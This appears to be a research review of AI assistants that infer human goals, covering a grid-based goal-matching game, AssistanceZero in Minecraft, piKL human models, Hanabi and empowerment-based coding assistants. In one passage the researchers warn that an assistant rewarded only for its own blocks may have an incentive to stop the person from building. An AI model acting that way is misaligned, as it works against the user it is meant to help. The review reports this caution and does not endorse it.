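P(g | moves) ∝ P(g) × π(a₁ | s₁, g) × π(a₂ | s₂, g) × …

Here g is a possible goal for the AI, and π(a | s, g) is the probability that a level-0 player with that goal would make move a in situation s. A robot arm uses the same calculation to infer a user's goal, but in this game the person infers the AI's goal.

Suppose a human-like player heading for the star would go up 60 per cent of the time, and one heading for the triangle would do so 30 per cent of the time. If the two goals are equally likely at first, one move up raises the probability of the star to 0.67, and three moves up raise it to 0.89. Someone who expects perfect play would rule out the triangle after a single move up if no shortest path to it includes going up.

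The belief-aware AI learns by playing with a simulated level-1 partner, whose belief about the AI is always partly false. The partner assumes the AI ignores other players, but the AI has learned to choose moves with the partner's reaction in mind.

### Predicting people's moves

To build the clone, the researchers recorded 190 people, who each played 30 games with one of three simple programs. They told each person which shape to head for, so they knew what that person was supposed to want. They trained the clone on about 136,000 decisions by 152 people and tested it on about 17,000 decisions by 19 others.

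The clone predicted 79.0 per cent of the test moves correctly, compared with 44.6 per cent for a model that assumed people take the shortest path. People's play was far from perfect. Only 55.0 per cent of games ended with both players at the same shape, even though the instructions had named it, and 15.8 per cent ended in a collision.

The experiment did not include a noisy-rational model, but one built on the same values would also have scored 44.6 per cent, because the most valuable move remains the most likely one at any β above zero. Changing β only makes the model more or less confident. The clone would therefore also predict moves more accurately than the Boltzmann formula. This doesn't show how realistic a partner the formula would make for training an AI, since that depends on how often the simulated partner makes each move, including the unlikely ones.

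Some of the lead may also come from ties. If the goal is three squares up and three to the right, going up and going right are equally good. A model that has to predict one move will be wrong about half the time there, even about someone who never makes a mistake. A clone can learn which way people tend to go first.

### Training an agent to be understood

In the second experiment, 300 people looked at paths of four to eight moves and guessed which goal each player was heading for. They earned 3 cents for every correct guess. Each person saw paths from one of four agents.

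Two of the agents were not designed to make their goals clear. One took the shortest path, and the other moved as the clone would. People guessed each agent's goal correctly only about 55 to 60 per cent of the time, where chance was 50 per cent. Moving like a person evidently does not by itself make an agent's goal easier to guess.

The other two agents earned a bonus in training whenever a simulated observer inferred their true goal from their moves. One agent's observer assumed perfect play, and the other's assumed human-like play. The bonus made people's guesses about the agents' goals significantly more accurate. People guessed best when the agent had trained with the observer that assumed human-like play, getting more than 70 per cent correct.

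The two trained agents differed only in what they assumed about the observer, so this is good evidence that the cloned model improves on assuming perfect play. But the people in this experiment only judged recorded paths and didn't have to act on what they inferred.

### Five partners for 400 people

For the main live test, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned 400 people to one of five partners. Each person played three practice games and then 30 games for a bonus of 5 cents per match. This time, nobody told them which shape to aim for.

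One partner had trained in self-play, one with the clone, and one with the level-1 model. The other two had trained with varied populations of AI partners and no human data. One used Fictitious Co-Play, the method that did well in Overcooked. The other used maximum entropy population-based training, which rewards agents for playing differently from one another. Both populations had eight members, a size the researchers chose after trying several in simulation.

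The researchers had already tried all five partners with simulated people in 10,000 random layouts. The table shows the average team reward.

| AI partner | With a simulated person who ignores the AI's goal | With a simulated person who infers it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Maximum entropy population | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Clone-trained | 0.63 | 0.66 |
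| Belief-aware | 0.58 | 0.77 |

The belief-aware partner was much the best with a person who watched, but the clone-trained partner was better with one who didn't.

With real people, the belief-aware partner scored highest, beating the clone-trained partner (p < 0.0001). Self-play did significantly worse than each of the other four partners, including the clone-trained one (p < 0.0001). Fictitious Co-Play did not differ significantly from the clone-trained partner or the other population-trained partner (p > 0.1). The main text gives these p-values but not the average scores, which appear in a chart with an axis from 0.5 to 0.9.

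The live results fit a mixture of the two simulated people better than they fit the level-1 model alone, although Yu and colleagues conclude that real people behave as that model describes. If everyone had followed the level-1 model, self-play should have done about as well as Fictitious Co-Play, but it did much worse. If half of the people watched their partner, the simulated scores would average 0.57 for self-play, 0.60 and 0.62 for the population-trained partners, 0.65 for the clone-trained partner and 0.67 for the belief-aware one. That order is consistent with all the significant differences in the live results. Based on the same scores, the belief-aware partner would do better on average than the clone-trained one as long as more than about a third of people watched their partner.

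The results also depended on the layout. In one layout that Yu and colleagues examined, the 12 people with the belief-aware partner did significantly better than the 13 with the self-play partner. In another, the 11 people with the belief-aware partner and the 9 with the self-play partner did about equally well.

The tie between Fictitious Co-Play and the clone-trained partner bears on the dispute about human data in Overcooked. Strouse and colleagues' clone learned from only a few recorded games, which may have limited its performance. Here the clone learned from 152 people, and the partner trained with it still had no significant advantage over Fictitious Co-Play, which uses no human data. With about 80 people per partner, though, the experiment could have missed a small difference.

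### A second game without collisions

An appendix describes earlier experiments with 1,100 other people and smaller, six-by-six grids. The person and the AI moved on separate grids that both could see, so they couldn't get in each other's way, but they still had to reach the same shape to score.

People playing alone on this grid were closer to perfect play. A model that assumed they took the shortest path predicted 71.3 per cent of their moves, and a model trained to imitate human play predicted 84.2 per cent.

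In the live test, 300 people each played 20 games with one of three partners. As in the larger game, the clone-trained partner beat the self-play partner (p = 0.0166), and the belief-aware partner beat the clone-trained one (p < 0.0001). The same ranking with new people in a second game makes it unlikely that the belief-aware partner won by chance, but it is less clear why it won.

### How well the model describes people's beliefs

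On the smaller grid, the researchers also tested the belief model directly. They showed 200 people 25 paths each, asked them to guess the player's goal, and compared their guesses with the model's predictions of those guesses. They scored the predictions by cross-entropy, where lower is better, as in the Overcooked tests.

| Prediction of the person's guess | Agreement with people | Cross-entropy |
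|---|---|---|
| The person expects perfect play | 49.8% | 0.928 |
| The person expects human-like play | 57.6% | 0.751 |
| The person guesses the true goal | 59.4% | 0.663 |

The cloned version predicted people's guesses better than the classical one, which matched them no more often than chance. But both had a worse cross-entropy than a model that gave each goal a probability of 0.5 every time, which would score ln 2, or 0.693. The cloned version picked the goal that people guessed slightly more than half the time, but it was much too confident. If it had always given its preferred goal a probability of 57.6 per cent, its cross-entropy would have been about 0.68, barely better than chance. Assuming that people get the answer right predicted their guesses better than either belief model.

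This makes the live result on the same grid puzzling. In simulation, the belief-aware partner scored 0.78 with a person who inferred its goal as the level-1 model describes, and the clone-trained partner scored 0.73. With a person who ignored the partner's goal, the belief-aware partner scored only 0.46 and the clone-trained partner 0.76. Since the belief-aware partner scored 0.05 higher with the first kind of person and 0.30 lower with the second, it should have come out ahead only if at least 85 per cent of people followed the level-1 model. In the live experiment it came out well ahead, yet people's guesses agreed with that model only 57.6 per cent of the time.

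The belief-aware partner may therefore have won because it was easier to read, and probably not because the model described people's beliefs accurately. It trained with a partner that reacted to its moves, so it earned more reward when its moves pointed clearly to one goal. Even people who are generally poor at inferring goals may manage it when the evidence is obvious. In the on-screen test by Liu and colleagues, people correctly named the inferred goal in about half of the trials, and legible movement alone raised that share to almost all. Their method uses the Boltzmann formula, so an agent may not need a clone or a level-1 model to benefit from being legible.

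Flexibility could also explain part of the gain. The clone learned from people who had been told which goal to pursue, so it had few examples of anyone changing their mind. An agent that trains with the clone therefore gets little practice with partners who switch from the star to the triangle halfway. The level-1 partner does switch, and so do real people who choose their own goals. If so, the clone-trained partner did worse because of the recordings, not because cloning can't capture how people react. Yu and colleagues found that the clone predicted people's moves better when its inputs included both players' earlier moves. A clone trained that way on recordings of free play might learn how people respond to a partner without an explicit model of their beliefs.

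These explanations are compatible, but further live games could test them separately. The agents that had learned to be understood did not play in the live games. If a self-play agent with the same bonus for being understood did as well as the belief-aware partner, readable movement would be enough to explain that partner's performance. A partner trained with a clone of free play would test the role of flexibility.

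A third useful addition would be a noisy-rational version of the level-1 model, since none of the live conditions used a fitted Boltzmann model. It would require fitting only one number. An observer who expects a noisy-rational partner treats a detour as unlikely rather than impossible, which could explain some of the cloned version's lead over the classical one.

People may also come to read an agent better, or differently, as they get used to it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people keep inferring goals in the same way, which may not hold over longer use.

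### Other live tests of partners that model people's beliefs

Yu and colleagues first posted their paper in June 2024 and revised it in May 2025. The 2026 study by Callaghan and colleagues, in which people taught an agent, included a control that the goal-matching game lacked.

Participants taught an agent a sorting rule by placing cards in two bins. Under one rule, for example, red cards go in the first bin, blue cards in the second, and green cards in either. After each card, the agent gave feedback on what it had learned. People tend to keep showing red and blue cards, which fit the rule they have in mind, and to neglect cards that would eliminate other possibilities. They may also believe the agent has learned the rule when it hasn't.

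The belief-aware agent estimated what its teacher thought the agent knew. When the teacher seemed to be wrong about this, the agent made two statements instead of one. It first acknowledged what the teacher seemed to be teaching, then indicated how sure it was about some part of the rule, for example by naming an alternative that was still possible.

An agent that says more might get better lessons simply because it gives more information. Callaghan and colleagues therefore had two ordinary agents each make two statements too, both about how sure they were. One made them when the agent with the belief model would have, and the other made them at random moments. Each of the 30 people in the analysis taught all three agents, in varying orders.

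After two statements, people chose more informative cards with the belief-aware agent than with either of the two ordinary agents (p < 0.003 for both comparisons). One of the ordinary agents also made its two statements at times set by the belief model, so the advantage over that agent came from what the belief-aware agent said. Timing also helped. After single statements, which were of the same kind for all three agents, people chose more informative cards with the two agents that used the belief model's timing than with the one that spoke at random times.

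The better lessons saved people little effort. People needed fewer cards with the belief-aware agent than with the ordinary agent with the same timing (p < 0.044), but the overall difference among the three agents was only marginal (p < 0.082). The lessons took about as long, and people were no more confident that the agent had learned. They rated the belief-aware agent's feedback as more useful, although many wrote that the agents were equally easy to teach or that they couldn't tell them apart.

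An agent that explains itself in words can also hinder people when the work is fast. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), people shared a real-time task with a language-model agent that could infer their state. Teams did worse when the person and the agent could both send messages, and most participants thought talking added to their workload. In the goal-matching game, the AI could show its goal only by moving, so the person spent no time reading messages or writing replies.

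## Building houses in Minecraft with an assistance-game assistant

In the goal-matching game, each player had only two shapes to choose from. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant for a task with vastly more possible goals: helping someone build a house in Minecraft. The person sees the target house as a transparent blueprint laid over the game. The assistant can't see it and has to infer what to build from the person's actions.

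The building site measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position holds one of ten block types, including air. This allows more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals. The robot arms kept a separate probability for every object on a table, but there are too many houses for that, so the software estimates how likely each block type is at each position. It can therefore represent a house it has never seen, unlike a robot with a fixed list of goals, although it may still predict an unusual house badly.

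At each step, both players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. They share a reward, gaining a point for each change that brings the site closer to the blueprint and losing one for each change that takes it further away. The assistant needs little information about the goal to give some kinds of help. For example, once the person has dug the outline of a foundation, the assistant can safely dig out the middle. It needs much more information to add the final decorations.

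### Why ordinary reinforcement learning did almost nothing

The researchers first trained the assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. It practised with a model trained to imitate recorded players. PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the blueprint, but when the blueprint was hidden, the assistant built 0.0 per cent of the house.

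If a correct block gains a point and a wrong one loses a point, building raises the score on average only when the assistant is right more than half the time. An untrained assistant is usually wrong and loses nothing by not building, so under PPO it learned to stop building before it learned to recognise what the person wanted. The reward was also noisy, because it included points for the person's own moves and because even a sensible guess sometimes lost a point.

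The researchers then rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and gave it extra training in choosing the right type. Its contribution rose to 7.2 per cent. But they warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant may have an incentive to stop the person from placing blocks.

### Predicting, searching and acting

The paper's solution, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network takes in everything both players have done and makes four estimates: which block belongs at each position, what the person will do next, how much reward is still to come, and which of the assistant's actions look promising.

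The software then searches ahead by picking a promising action for the assistant, drawing a likely action for the person from its prediction, and working out how the site would look. It scores this step by averaging over the possible blueprints. If there is a 70 per cent chance that stone belongs in an empty position and a 30 per cent chance that the position should stay empty, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. If the chance of stone is only 40 per cent, placing it is worth −0.2 points, so the assistant does better to wait for more evidence.

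The search continues from the imagined site, with new predictions, until it reaches a new situation, where it uses the network's estimate of future reward. During training, it repeats this process 100 times for each decision and favours the action it has explored most, which tends to have the best results.

After each batch of practice, the software trains the network to predict the true blueprint, the simulated person's actions and the reward more accurately, and to pick the actions that the search favoured. The network needs memory because evidence about the house builds up over many steps, and a version without memory contributed nothing.

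When paired with the cloned player, AssistanceZero cut the player's place and break actions from 200 to 158 and built 27 per cent of the house itself. The share of the house that was finished rose from 71 to 80 per cent. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the search helped only during training.

### Search combined with imitation

These results depend on which simulated person the assistant trains with. Laidlaw and colleagues tested eight such human models against recordings of people building. Two learned from reward alone. One was approximately noisy-rational and trained using PPO with a bonus for random variation, and the other was a stronger planner trained using AlphaZero. Three more were clones, trained on recordings of people building alone, on recordings of people building with an expert helper, or on both. The last three combined each clone with search,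 using a method called piKL.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed piKL because clones of strong players in games such as chess tend to play worse than the people they imitate. A piKL player seeks reward but pays a penalty for departing from the clone's behaviour. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, write its probability for each action as

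P(a) ∝ c(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here c(a) is the clone's probability for the action, Q(a) is the action's value, and λ sets how closely the model follows the clone. This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ, except that each action's weight is multiplied by the clone's probability. If the clone gives every action the same probability, the formula reduces to the ordinary noisy-rational model. As λ grows without limit, β approaches 0 and the formula reduces to the clone.

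Suppose recorded builders choose an inefficient move 70 per cent of the time and a better one, worth 1 point more, the other 30 per cent. At β = 1, the noisy-rational model gives the better move a probability of 0.73, the clone gives it 0.30, and piKL gives it 0.54. A piKL model can therefore predict a repeated error and still represent the person as trying to finish the house.

In Minecraft, the researchers used a search method that makes the same trade-off with a slightly different penalty, so the probabilities don't follow the formula exactly. They adjusted the pull towards the clone until the simulated player predicted people's actions fairly well and built about as fast as they did. After three minutes, the chosen version had built 26 per cent of the house, compared with 25 per cent for people and 39 per cent for a version with a weaker pull.

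The piKL player also plans as though its partner will do nothing. Javdani's robot-arm software used a similar simplification, assuming that users ignore the assistance.

### Which simulated builder trained the best assistant

The table shows how well each model predicted real people, and how useful an assistant trained with that model was to two simulated players. The piKL player and the cloned player in the last two columns both learned from all the recordings. Lower numbers are better throughout.

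| Human model used in training | Cross-entropy, people alone | Cross-entropy, people with a helper | piKL player's actions | Cloned player's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisy-rational | 12.23 | 12.24 | 230 | 191 |
| AlphaZero planner | 6.85 | 6.52 | 215 | 192 |
| Clone, people alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 208 | 164 |
| Clone, people with a helper | 2.13 | 2.06 | 204 | 163 |
| Clone, all recordings | 1.89 | 1.99 | 204 | 166 |
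| piKL, people alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 192 | 171 |
| piKL, people with a helper | 2.25 | 2.29 | 187 | 166 |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 2.20 | 183 | 159 |
| No assistant | – | – | 250 | 200 |

The two reward-based models produced the least useful assistants. Paired with the piKL player, the assistant trained on the approximately noisy-rational model saved 20 of 250 actions, while the best assistant saved 67. One likely reason is that the noisy-rational builder had finished 79 per cent of a house after three minutes, so an assistant training with it had little left to do and little time to learn.

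This is evidence against one noisy-rational model. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report fitting its level of randomness to the recordings, so a better-tuned version might have done better.

The advantage of piKL over plain cloning depends on the test player. Assistants trained on piKL models clearly did better than those trained on cloned models when tested with the piKL player, but the two groups were about level with the cloned player, at 159 to 171 actions for piKL and 163 to 166 for cloning. Assistants may do better with partners who resemble the ones they practised with. The piKL player is probably the better guide to real people because it builds at about their speed. Each result comes from only 100 games, so differences of a few actions mean little.

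Laidlaw and colleagues also found that one of the reward-based players in the simulations needed more actions with every assistant (401 to 537) than alone (389).

### Sixteen people and three helpers

For the live study, the researchers chose the assistant trained with the piKL model of all the recordings. Each of 16 participants built the same house five times. After a practice build, they built it once alone and once each with AssistanceZero, a supervised assistant and an expert human helper. The researchers balanced the order of these four builds across participants. Participants weren't told which helper was which, and no helper had seen the house before.

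The supervised assistant learned in two stages, much as many language-model assistants do. It first learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 games played by a clone, with the blueprints removed. It then learned to imitate a human helper from nine recorded sessions. The researchers tuned it carefully, trying 540 combinations of training settings, but nine sessions are very few. It might have performed better with many more recordings.

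| Helper | Mean helpfulness rating (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Supervised assistant | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

People placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than they did alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). This count includes blocks they placed or broke to fix the assistant's mistakes, but not walking or looking around. The researchers don't report whether people finished sooner. Participants rated AssistanceZero clearly higher than the supervised assistant, which they described as no help at all.

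In simulation, with the piKL player, the same assistant cut the player's actions from 245 to 179 and built 26 per cent of the house. The supervised assistant cut them only to 241. The assistant that did better in simulation also did better with real players, but the size of the saving in simulation does not predict its size with real players.

No participant used an assistant trained on any of the other seven human models. The study is good evidence that the whole system helped people, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from piKL, or whether an assistant trained with a noisy-rational builder would have helped less.

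### A live test of piKL in Hanabi

The closest evidence on piKL from live play comes from the card game Hanabi, in which two players share a score of up to 25. Hu and colleagues trained one agent with a model that imitated recorded players and another with piKL models that covered a range of skill levels. In the first experiment, 56 people of mixed ability each played one game with each agent and one with a human expert they didn't know. They averaged 17.2 points with the piKL-based agent, 16.7 with the imitation-trained agent and 14.5 with the human experts. The difference between the two agents was not statistically significant.

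The researchers then asked experts to play repeatedly with both agents, expecting piKL to be more useful with strong players. The experts averaged 22.2 points with the piKL-based agent and 21.2 with the other (p = 0.097). They reached the maximum score in 32 and 23 per cent of games, respectively (p = 0.058). These results suggest a modest advantage for the piKL-based agent, but neither difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

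Even a clear win for the piKL-based agent would not have shown that its human model was the cause, because the agent also learned to keep its own moves human-like and searched ahead during play to avoid serious mistakes. Both agents depended on a clone trained on about 235,000 games, compared with 18 recorded sessions in Minecraft.

### Learning from a user's corrections

In a video from Laidlaw and colleagues, AssistanceZero builds the stone walls of a house one block too high. The person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then breaks the rest. This kind of response impressed participants in the live study.

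The network learned to predict the blueprint from both players' actions, without a programmed rule for corrections. Its input includes who last changed each position. When a person removes a block that the assistant placed, that block was probably wrong, and its neighbours probably are too, because walls in these houses tend to be level.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that each block in the top row is wrong. Breaking one is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, so it leaves the row alone. If one correction by the person raises that chance to 90 per cent, breaking each remaining block is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points, so the assistant clears the row and saves the person several more actions.

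The same inference could spread a person's mistake. If someone misreads the blueprint and breaks a correct block, the assistant might remove the whole row. A single mistake is easy to repair in Minecraft, but a person who kept misreading the blueprint in the same way would keep giving the assistant false evidence. The researchers did not test this, and they describe how the assistant responds to corrections only through examples and participants' comments, without a measured comparison.

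Minecraft is also forgiving because a person can keep building while the assistant makes a mistake elsewhere on the site. The user reaching for an unlisted drawer could not work separately from the robot, because both were moving the same arm.

### Helping without inferring the goal

AssistanceZero succeeds by predicting what the person wants. Another approach tries to give people more influence over what happens next, without inferring what they want. Researchers usually measure this influence as empowerment, which is high when a person's choice of action makes a large difference to the future. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), the assistant earns reward when the future is easier to predict from both its own action and the person's than from its own action alone.

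*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to programming. Its assistant, Empower, suggests code as someone types. It learns to write the next few lines when they are routine, because typing them gives the programmer little influence over the finished program, and to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

The researchers found the stopping points by using a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was, without showing it the problem the program was meant to solve. They multiplied the probabilities of successive tokens, the small pieces into which a language model divides text, and ended the training example before the product fell below a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.8 and the tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.50, the product is 0.81 after three tokens and 0.41 after four,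 so the assistant would learn to suggest the first three.

Eighteen people tried Empower in a double-blind study. Each worked on a programming problem alone for 25 minutes, then with Empower and a comparison assistant for 15 minutes each, in random order. The comparison assistant was the same language model without Empower's training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Result | Empower | Untrained assistant |
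|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using Empower more (p = 0.015). Empower's higher acceptance rate is less impressive because it made far fewer suggestions. Each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and about 21 from the untrained assistant. Ellis and colleagues don't report whether people solved more of the problem with Empower, so the study is better evidence that people prefer fewer and shorter interruptions than that Empower helps them program better.

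Neither assistant tried to infer the programmer's goal, so the study can't show whether avoiding goal inference is better than doing it well. Empower also needs a learned predictor of what someone will write next, though it doesn't model why they write it. A language model wrote the programs used for training, and the researchers treated them as if a person had written them.

The Minecraft results give some reason for caution about assistants that take only predictable actions. Before its second stage of training, the supervised assistant took only actions that it predicted with high confidence the person would take, and it built 2.3 per cent of the house with the piKL player. AssistanceZero built 26 per cent because it could use its prediction of the house to work on a different part. Completing predictable actions is better suited to code, where every accepted line saves typing.

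Assistance without goals can also harm people the assistant isn't trying to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant can increase one user's influence over the future while reducing a bystander's.

### Later work

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises assistance games for assuming that a person has a true reward function and that the assistant can identify it. In Minecraft, the blueprint guaranteed both. Someone designing their own house might change their mind halfway through, and an assistant that had inferred the original plan would then build the wrong house. The paper proposes giving people power to pursue many possible goals, but the idea that this is enough to make an assistant useful is still a working hypothesis.

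Other researchers still build assistants that infer goals. *MindZero* (2026) studies a helper that watches an agent assemble coloured blocks on a grid and must guess which two the agent wants. The helper may have to undo its work if it commits too early, but it has little left to contribute if it waits too long. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* presents an open-source Minecraft demonstration that follows the AssistanceZero set-up.

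Laidlaw and colleagues also proposed training language-model assistants in assistance games, with another language model playing the user. Such an assistant would have a reason to ask about unclear requests. But *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that simulated users differ from real ones, who rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

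Two other studies addressed that gap with real people. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) recruited people to play the user in a shopping task, to check its simulated user against them. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained assistants with simulated users who left out parts of their requests, then tested the assistants with real users. It measured the burden of the conversation as well as the quality of the result, since a question that improves the answer still takes up the user's time.
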